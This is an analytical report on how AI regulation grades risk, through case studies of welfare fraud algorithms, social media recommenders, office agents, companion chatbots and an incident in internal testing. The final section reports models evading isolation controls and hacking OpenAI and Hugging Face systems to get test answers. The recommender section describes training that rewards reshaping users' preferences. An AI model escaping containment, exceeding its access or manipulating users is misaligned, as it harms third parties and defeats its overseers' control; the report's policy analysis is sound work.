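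In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This was the same kind of mistake as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, made independently. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages. Employers often failed to do this, so some of the reversals may have cleared people who had cheated.

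Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The agency is replacing MiDAS with a $78 million system, according to a letter from its director (Dale, 2023).

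### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

These governments took so little care that carelessness might explain all the harm. Two Dutch cities offer a partial test of that explanation. Rotterdam began using a model in 2017 to rank everyone in the city on welfare by their risk of fraud, and suspended it in 2021. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and neighbourhood, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

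Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to examine more closely. As MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, the city used only 15 inputs, left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a model whose workings people could inspect. It also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the project. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications, and the city abandoned it.

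Smart Check had about as much agency as the national tax authority's model. Both were trained on past investigations to choose which applications to pass to an official. The tax authority's model became part of a national scandal, while Smart Check ended as a disappointing pilot. The comparison is imperfect because Smart Check ran for only a few months, but the difference in harm clearly didn't come from a difference in agency. Amsterdam treated the use as dangerous from the start and was willing to stop the pilot.

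### How much agency the systems had

Chan and colleagues didn't score these systems. The table applies their four characteristics to each.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Some: it learned its own weights | Fairly low: officials decided, though a flag delayed payment | Some: trained to predict incorrect applications | None |
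| Robodebt | None: people wrote the rule | High | Low | None |
| MiDAS | Low | High until August 2015 | Low | None |
| Smart Check | Some | Low: officials decided | Some | None |

The coding agent in the previous section, which can log in to live servers, scores high or fairly high on all four. None of the welfare systems scores high on more than one. A grade based on agency would therefore put all of them well below the coding agent, including the one used to pursue 400,000 people for money.

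### Would a human check have prevented the harm?

Supporters of grading by agency can reasonably reply that Robodebt and MiDAS score high on directness of impact, because people could face a debt or an accusation before any official had looked properly at their case. On this view, the harm came from removing human review, a change that a scale of agency should register.

This explains much about Robodebt. The scheme pursued an average of more than 7,500 new people a month, which the department could hardly have managed if staff had needed to obtain payslips for each one. An official who looked at the student's payslips would have seen that the income stopped mid-year. Michigan's remedy also supports this explanation, since the agency now leaves fraud findings to trained staff.

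But a human check helps only if the person is allowed to reject the method. An official ordered to treat averaged income as real income would have done the same division and raised the same debt, only more slowly. Members of an appeals tribunal, who had the authority to disagree, examined individual cases and rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued.

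The reply fits the Dutch case much less well. An official handled the applications that the model selected and had the power to decide them. However, the tax authority told the privacy regulator that this official did not know why the model had selected an application. The official knew that the model had rated it as risky, but not whether the reason was an implausibly distant childcare provider or the applicant's citizenship.

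The check was still useful without the reasons, because the official could ask for evidence, and if the evidence was in order the tax authority released the payment with any arrears. But an official who receives a file marked as risky, without being told why, will probably look for anything wrong with it. Under rules that treated a missing signature as grounds for reclaiming everything, that search could ruin a family that had done nothing dishonest.

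A defender of the agency view could say that such a check is human review in name only, so the Dutch model had a more direct impact than the table suggests. That seems partly right, especially as a flag could hold up a payment before anyone had found a mistake. But then, to score directness, a grader has to find out what the officials know about each file, how many files they handle and what rules they must apply, not just whether a human is involved. These are facts about the benefits office, so the agency score would depend heavily on deployment context.

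Directness alone does not justify a high grade either. Library software that sends fines for late books acts as directly as Robodebt did. They differ in how much money is involved, whether the people who receive the letters can afford to pay, and how easily they can contest a mistake. Those who would grade by agency are right that removing a check made Robodebt and MiDAS worse, but a regulator would need to look at the use first to know how much the check mattered.

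### Capability and the legal definition of AI

None of these systems would have met the capability thresholds that companies reserve for catastrophic risks, and lowering the thresholds wouldn't help. Robodebt's central operation was division, and a more capable program that could read payslips or detect a change of job would have raised fewer false debts. Yet a scale on which greater capability always means greater risk would rate that program as more dangerous.

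Grading by use does better. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If the three systems had operated in the EU under the Act, their purposes would have matched this entry. But Annex III covers only "AI systems", and the Act's definition of that term may exclude the system with the most victims.

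Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, operates with some level of autonomy and may but need not adapt after deployment. It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets a very low threshold for autonomy, which a program meets if it produces an output that nobody has controlled by hand or specified exactly. Most doubtful cases depend on whether the system makes inferences.

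The guidelines recognise two families of techniques that allow a system to infer, which are machine learning and reasoning from knowledge encoded by experts, as in early systems for medical diagnosis. The definition excludes programs that only carry out fixed rules written by people. It also excludes very simple predictors, even if they technically count as machine learning. The Commission's example is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

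Robodebt would probably fail this test because its software applied an averaging rule that people had written. The Dutch model would probably pass, because the guidelines name fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. This is arguable, because the guidelines also exclude certain uses of long-established statistical methods such as logistic regression, and a scorecard that adds up points can look much like one of those.

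MiDAS is harder to classify. Its wage averaging looks like basic data processing, but a program that applies a large set of expert rules to new claims might count as a knowledge-based system. The guidelines aren't binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically, so a court could disagree with any of these readings.

One good reason to define AI narrowly is that a law on AI would otherwise cover every spreadsheet in a benefits office. Another is that other laws also apply to simple software. The Dutch regulator relied on data protection law, and Australia's Federal Court ruled against Robodebt without needing an AI statute.

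In this area, though, the definition sorts systems by technique, while the danger comes from how they are used. This gives an agency a reason to choose a cruder method. An agency that trains a model to detect overpayments takes on the duties for high-risk systems, but it may avoid them all by averaging people's incomes instead. Lawmakers could close the gap by applying those duties to any automated decision about public benefits, whatever software makes it. This would change the Act's scope but keep its method of grading by use.

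### Were the algorithms to blame at all?

All of this assumes that the software caused the harm. Another view is that law and administration did, and that the algorithms were incidental.

The Dutch evidence for this is strong. Amnesty International, which wrote a report about the risk model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The numbers support that description. If the model sent officials 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2019, it selected about 8,400, far fewer than the roughly 42,000 recognised victims. The true number may be higher because of the 0.8 rule, but probably not five times as high.

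People did much of the rest. A separate team looked for organised fraud, often through childcare providers, and the tax authority says it did not use the model to choose those cases. Staff searched databases themselves, sometimes by nationality. Amnesty International reports that an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

The criteria for compensating a parent for biased treatment also do not depend on whether an algorithm selected that parent. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials look at five things to decide whether the tax authority treated a parent with bias: whether it stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, demanded too many documents, ran a zero-tolerance investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

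Both the faulty averaging rule and the automation were necessary for harm on the scale of Robodebt. If the department had kept the automation but used actual fortnightly earnings, most of the false debts would have disappeared. Averaging earnings by hand would still have produced false debts, but far fewer. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner writes that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways in which the scheme had failed the public.

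The administrative explanation is therefore mostly right about the Netherlands and about half right about Australia. It goes too far if it implies that the software was neutral. The Dutch model gave non-citizens a higher risk score in every application it processed, and the officials who might have objected could not see it doing so.

If harsh recovery rules and a lack of redress did most of the damage, that weakens the case for agency more than the case for use, because a regulator who starts from the use at least has a reason to examine both. Redress is already among the criteria for adding a use to Annex III. But the duties that follow from a high-risk grade mainly concern the system. A bias test might have led the Dutch tax authority to remove the citizenship indicator years earlier, but testing the model would not have removed the €3,000 rule.

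## Recommender algorithms: wide harm and disputed agency

The welfare systems severely harmed people who could each point to a debt or a stopped payment. Recommender algorithms, which choose what people see on social media, rarely leave such evidence. A single post seldom matters much, but the largest platforms have billions of users. Chan and colleagues list mental health problems, political polarisation and the spread of fake news among the harms that social media is suspected of contributing to, and they find evidence on both sides for many of these. It is also unclear how much agency a recommender has.

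### How a feed ranker works

When someone opens a social media app, the platform collects candidate posts, often a thousand or more, from accounts the person follows and from elsewhere. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it or share it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight its staff chose, adds up the results for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

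Twitter, now called X, published the weights its ranking formula was using in April 2023. A like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. On these two terms alone, the photo scores 0.185 (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5). An angry political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.425. The political post therefore appears first, although the user is less likely to like it. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting more anger. The formula did include large penalties, for instance for posts the user was likely to report.

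Researchers call a ranker like this myopic because it optimizes for the user's immediate response without accounting for how today's feed might change what the user wants next month.

### Training on long-run engagement

Reinforcement learning can also account for rewards that arrive long after an action. A platform might reward the total time a user spends on the app over several weeks, so the value of showing a post includes its effect on later visits.

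Suppose a user watches a mixed feed for 30 minutes a day. The same user would watch a feed of conspiracy videos for only 20 minutes a day at first, but would acquire a taste for them after ten days and then watch for 50. A myopic ranker, which maximises only the current day's watch time, would choose the mixed feed. Over 30 days, the mixed feed yields 900 minutes and the conspiracy feed 1,200 (10 × 20 + 20 × 50). A ranker trained on the monthly total would come to favour the conspiracy videos if the pattern appeared in its data, even if nobody had set it the goal of changing people's tastes.

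*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. For example, inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, which would improve the system's score.

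Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a training method can act on. Ordinary training tends to hide the incentive to change users, because the model is not rewarded for later effects. They tested this with a simple prediction problem in which a bad prediction now made later targets easier to predict. Models with ordinary training gave their best prediction each time. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several models side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many models now learned to make bad predictions, because those that had made their later targets easier scored better and were less likely to be replaced.

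In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests change earlier, faster and more. Krueger and colleagues had built such changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a training method can make them worse. Moving the models between different groups of users worked as a remedy in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

This result makes it harder to distinguish myopic systems from long-run ones. A company might train a myopic ranker, test two versions for three months and keep whichever brings more users back. That process resembles the outer loop, except that engineers run it. The company would then be doing the long-term planning, and an inspector who examined only the software would miss it.

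Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders trained with reinforcement learning in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A system that maximises long-run engagement therefore gains by moving users towards those preferences. In their simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' tastes towards a single point, and a myopic recommender did so less strongly.

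Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by how much users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had developed "naturally", meaning under a recommender that picked items at random. On this measure the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. The baseline is debatable, because it might penalise a recommender for changing people's tastes in the way a good music teacher does. The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms.

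Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning. However, the Meta paper they cite is mainly about choosing which notifications to send, a narrower task than ranking the whole feed. The incentive is well argued, but its practical importance is unknown because public documents don't show how much of what a user sees today depends on long-run training.

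### One system, opposite agency grades

The table scores both kinds of ranker on the three agency scales. The entries are interpretations of the definitions, not published scores.

| Scale | Myopic ranker | Ranker trained on long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification | High | High |
| Directness of impact | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | High | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | High |
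| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 4 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Generality | 1 | 1 |
| Mitchell and colleagues: control of program flow | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

On the first scale, a recommender trained on long-run engagement has about as much agency as a coding agent with a login to live servers. On the last scale, the recommender is at the opposite end from the coding agent because its program runs the same steps in the same order whatever scores the model produces. A regulator could use one published scale to put the recommender in the strictest grade and another to exempt it.

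Much of the disagreement is about whether the user counts as a human check on the system. Chan and colleagues ask whether a human intervenes between the system and the world, and no employee approves a feed before it appears. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably call the environment "mediated", which treats the user as an intervening human who can ignore a bad post. But if the harm is a change in the user, the user is what the system acts on and can hardly also serve as the check. Carroll and colleagues take this second view in their model, and it seems the better one for harms such as compulsive use or a shift in political opinions. When readers of a post commit violence, however, a human decision does come between the system and the harm.

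### What the experiments found

The largest feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a study, conducted with Meta, of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a random part of each group saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic feed. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

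The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, although many people took the result as good news about the algorithm. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that such studies could not determine whether earlier exposure had already had an effect. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) raised another problem in a letter to *Science*. Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election to limit misinformation, so the algorithm in the comparison may not have been the usual one.

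In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

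Switching the algorithm off had little effect in either experiment, so the two are consistent where they overlap. Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was off. Their experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works.

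These results come from one platform in one year, and the people who showed the effect had previously been using a non-default feed. Whether a shift in opinion counts as harm is also a matter of judgement, since campaigners and newspapers shift opinions too. Recommender algorithms are unusual because a company can shift the opinions of millions of people by adjusting a formula, perhaps without intending to or knowing it.

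Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the feed instead, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in Science in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes either down or up. Moving these posts down made participants feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made them feel colder by about the same amount. According to The Decoder, the researchers say this is about as much as such feelings usually change in the US over three years.

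This is good evidence that the order of posts affects how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week or two. It is weaker evidence about X's own algorithm, because the researchers compared feeds they had altered themselves. Lowering the rank of hostile posts is also a practical option for platforms, since it doesn't require deleting anything.

The two most serious accusations against recommenders are that they contributed to mass violence and that they damage children's mental health. None of these experiments tested either accusation, and the evidence on both comes mostly from inquiries and courts.

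### Findings on Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook had roughly 20 million users in the country, and for most of them it was effectively the internet. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. But it did not say how much of the violence resulted from Facebook posts, and called for a thorough, independent examination of that question.

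Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding from leaked company documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees that Meta's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and contributed substantially to the atrocities. It also found that in 2014 the company had only one Burmese-speaking moderator working on Myanmar.

Both inquiries make a strong case that Facebook helped to spread hatred, but they can't separate the effect of its ranking from other causes, including an army that posted propaganda and a company that could barely read what its users wrote. A chronological feed would also have carried the propaganda, though perhaps to fewer people. No experiment will settle this, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the findings, given what was at stake.

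The Myanmar case also weakens the idea that recommenders are dangerous because they plan for the long term. Neither inquiry's findings depend on whether the feed was trained on long-run engagement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the suspected harms of social media do not involve such algorithms.

### US rulings on harm to minors

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Hers was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial, of two teenagers' claims, ended without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had settled before it began, Meta settled around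 the start, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported the last settlement, by Snap, on 2 November.

New Mexico's case against Meta went further. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the judge compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. His order would limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month and require the apps to hide "like" counts from them by default. Meta said it would appeal.

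The judge left algorithmic recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll alone. Other platforms use these features as well, he reasoned, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. This is a sensible concern in a case against one company, and it is also an argument for a general rule. (In October a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about misleading users on privacy.)

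Days after the August ruling, an appeals court allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat to go ahead. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) reports that the court rejected the companies' defence under Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The decision lets courts hear the claims but doesn't establish that they are true. Later that month, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026), Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states and territories up to $18 billion and to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta feared losing, but it doesn't establish what effect the apps had on users.

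The verdicts and the experiments address different questions. A jury in a civil case decides whether a company was careless and whether its carelessness contributed to the plaintiff's injuries. It does not estimate the effect on an average teenager, and people who sue are likely to be among the worst affected. Jurors also consider the product as a whole, so a verdict can't show how much of the harm came from the ranking. The ranking's effect might be hard to isolate even in experiments. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told the Associated Press that the evidence for each feature on its own will be weaker, because the combination makes the difference.

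### A tiny effect on a billion people

Suppose a feed raises a user's yearly chance of a depressive episode from 5% to 5.01%, or by one in 10,000. On a platform with a billion users, 100,000 extra people would have a depressive episode each year. If a start-up used the same ranker for 10,000 users, it would cause one extra case a year. The ranker's capability, agency and purpose are the same on both platforms, so the difference in harm comes entirely from reach, the number of people a system affects.

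An effect of this size is also very hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), an experiment would need about 75 million people in each group. The 2020 Facebook experiment had about 23,000 people in total. A null result from a study of that size can rule out large effects on the average user, but it cannot rule out harms that would be very serious across a whole platform. Only the platforms have enough users to run the larger experiment, and it would be unethical to run it just to count cases of depression.

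Reach multiplies benefits as well. If the same feed also spared two users in 10,000 a depressive episode by easing their loneliness, the platform would prevent a net 100,000 cases. A regulator can therefore infer from a large audience that an effect matters, but not whether it is good or bad. A popular weather app, for example, has enormous reach and hardly any risk. A tiny average effect may also consist of serious harm to a small group. Livingstone says there is ample evidence that more vulnerable children are more susceptible to the platforms' design.

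### How each variable grades a recommender

A feed ranker would score near zero on the leading AI companies' capability thresholds because it can't design a pathogen or attack a network. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns what a frontier model could do to people's beliefs, while a feed ranker influences people by choosing among posts that others have written. Capability still matters in a narrower sense, since a ranker that predicts engagement better may also be better at keeping people on the app too long, which no frontier safety policy tests for.

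Grading by use, as the EU AI Act does, also gives recommenders a low grade because Annex III does not list them. It does list systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a platform presents its ranker as a way to show people interesting posts. The X experiment found an effect on political opinions, but an unintended effect doesn't change a grade based on intended purpose. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could apply in an extreme case, though a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative and the harm significant.

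In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to expand the AI Act's high-risk list to include the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to suggest user-generated content. Negotiators left this out of the final text they agreed that December. According to the Act's preamble, the risk management rules of another law, the Digital Services Act, cover AI built into very large platforms.

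The case for dropping the proposal was reasonable, because platforms would otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of duties. Some high-risk requirements would also have suited recommenders poorly. Human oversight makes sense for a hiring tool that ranks 300 applicants, but it is hard to picture for software that assembles billions of feeds a day. With the proposal dropped, however, the duties fall on the platform as a business and not on the recommender as an AI system, so nobody has to test and document the recommender to the AI Act's standards.

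The EU's Digital Services Act uses reach to decide which online services face its strictest rules. These rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and how their recommenders contribute. They must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached the law.

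Reach does well on some of the tests for a grading variable. It tracks the number of people affected, which is one of the two factors in total harm, and providers can less easily evade a user count than a grade based on stated purpose. But it doesn't measure the other factor, the effect on each person, so the strictest tier includes Wikipedia, which has no feed designed to keep people scrolling. The law partly corrects for this by making each provider assess its own risks once the user count has set its tier, so Wikipedia should have less to fix than TikTok. In the terms used for AI systems, reach is part of deployment context. The law therefore still grades by context, but it starts from the number of users rather than the provider's stated purpose.

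A single EU-wide threshold also misses services that dominate a small place. A platform used by everyone in Ireland and nobody elsewhere would have a little over 5 million users, far below the threshold, although it could affect an Irish election more than any platform in the strictest tier. Facebook's 20 million users in Myanmar would not have reached 45 million either. A threshold based on the share of each country's population would catch such platforms, but it would also catch many harmless local services.

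## Harms that use tiers and capability thresholds miss

Welfare algorithms are hard cases mainly for grading by agency, but use tiers and capability thresholds also give some systems the wrong grade. This can happen because the variable doesn't track the harm, or because lawmakers or companies applied it badly, with an incomplete list, a misplaced threshold or duties that start too late. If a different list, threshold or starting date would correct the grade without changing the variable, the fault is in how the variable was applied.

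### An agent with no single purpose

Suppose a firm buys an AI agent for its office manager and connects it to the firm's email, files and web browser. On Monday the agent books flights. On Tuesday the manager asks it to fill a vacancy, and it ranks 200 applicants and invites the top eight to interview. The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but not booking flights. The same software did both tasks, so the system's purpose depends on what the manager asks it to do.

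Under the Act, the provider is supposed to decide that purpose before the sale. A provider that advertises the agent for almost any office task would take on the high-risk duties under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even if the agent mostly books flights. If the provider consistently rules out recruitment, the duties pass to the firm. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests in CEE Legal Matters that providers could argue they never designed the system for a high-risk task, unless their documentation mentions one.

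An agent can also arrive at a listed use by itself. If the manager writes only "get the accounts team back to full strength by March", the agent may decide to rank applicants, or it may suggest overtime for the existing staff. The Act shifts duties to a firm that changes a system's purpose, but here perhaps nobody at the firm decided to change it, and the manager might not learn that the agent had ranked anyone.

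The boundary between AI systems is also unclear. The agent might pass the applications to another company's screening tool and act on the result. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for AI providers, notes that the draft guidelines treat combined AI systems as a single system when deciding whether it is high-risk. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. But the guidelines don't explain how to decide where a system ends when it connects to many others, and larger systems tend to require more documentation, logging and oversight.

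The European Commission has a partial answer. When it decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, the autonomy and tool use of an agent built on that model can be decisive. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Designation would also put duties on the model's developer, who doesn't know that an office manager has just asked for a ranked list.

Adding more uses to Annex III would not help, because it already lists recruitment. The problem is that the Act defines use by intended purpose, which is a poor guide to an agent whose tasks nobody has chosen yet. Actual use still distinguishes Monday's work from Tuesday's, whereas capability and agency do not, because the agent has the same model, tools and permissions on both days. A rule could therefore still be based on use but apply to each task, for instance by requiring the agent to stop and tell the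 manager when a task falls under Annex III. How well this worked would depend on how reliably the agent recognised such tasks.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, often for months. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a character on the app Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the app maker's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The settlement did not establish how much the chatbot had contributed to his death.

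No entry in Annex III covers companionship, so the main EU duty on a text-based companion is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied to chatbots since August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It would probably have made little difference in the Florida case. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a notice above the boy's chats already reminded him that everything the characters said was made up, and that he knew he was not talking to a person. The duty protects people from being deceived, but they can still become dependent on a companion when they know it is software.

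A few other provisions might apply. The Act counts a system as emotion recognition, and so usually as high-risk, only if it infers emotions from biometric data. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice could qualify, but one that detects it in typed messages would not, even though it may hold just as much information about the user. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age could cover an extreme case, but a regulator would have to show that the system distorted someone's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

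Grading by capability or agency would not have raised the grade of an AI companion. Models far below any frontier threshold can converse fluently enough to be convincing companions, and a companion can do harm without any tools.

Supporters of use tiers can reply that lawmakers should amend the list. This is a good reply for apps sold as companions, because the high-risk duties would fit them fairly well. A provider would have to examine how its chatbot responds to users who talk about suicide and reduce the risks it found. But companionship does not fit any of the eight areas in Annex III, so the Commission could not add it without a new law.

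The reply works less well for general assistants. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They say in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. An entry for systems intended as companions would not obviously cover an assistant used for homework. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, addresses this by covering chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

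California thus regulates a use but defines it partly by what the chatbot can do. Annex III omits dedicated companion apps, which is a failure to apply use tiers properly. The homework helper that becomes a confidant is another case where the provider's stated purpose is the wrong basis for grading risk.

### Harm during internal testing

In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

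*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to do it this way. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic also reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into three companies' systems during a test as well.

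Use tiers could not have flagged the research model, because it had no customers and Annex III does not list hacking tests. A provider could have truthfully described the model's purpose as "internal testing", but that description would not have revealed the danger to Hugging Face.

The Act also leaves out most of this activity, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

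It is harder to say how the EU AI Act treats a model that a company uses but never releases. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open but offers a reading that reconciles the relevant provisions. Pistillo starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". The reading also relies on a passage in the preamble, under which a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

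| What a developer does with a model | Does the Act apply, on Pistillo's reading? |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests it before any deployment | Probably not |
| Builds it into a system for its own staff in the EU | Probably yes |
| Develops and uses it solely for scientific research | No |
| Releases it in the EU | Yes |

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act. The law firm Weil, by contrast, advises that models used only internally are generally outside the Act, unless they are essential to providing a product or service or affect people's rights.

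Neither reading settles the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI's staff were already using the research model in their work, and some of them were in the EU, Pistillo's argument could apply. If OpenAI was still only testing it, Article 2(8) probably excludes it, though Pistillo notes that it is unclear exactly which pre-deployment activities the exclusion covers. Developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout the model's life, including before release. On a narrow reading, the rules therefore oddly require more care during testing from a company that plans to sell a model than from one that plans to keep it.

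The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent requests for information to more than 30 developers in August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI had told the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

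Deleting Article 2(8) would bring the research model within the Act's scope, but the model would still not be graded high-risk because it had no listed use. The use tiers therefore miss it because they grade by use. Grading by a broader notion of deployment context might have worked better, since an inspector could have examined where the model was running and what it could reach if the isolation failed.

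Capability thresholds can cover unreleased models, so they were better placed to prevent the incident. But OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The duties therefore started too late, although capability was a suitable variable. OpenAI is already revising the framework.

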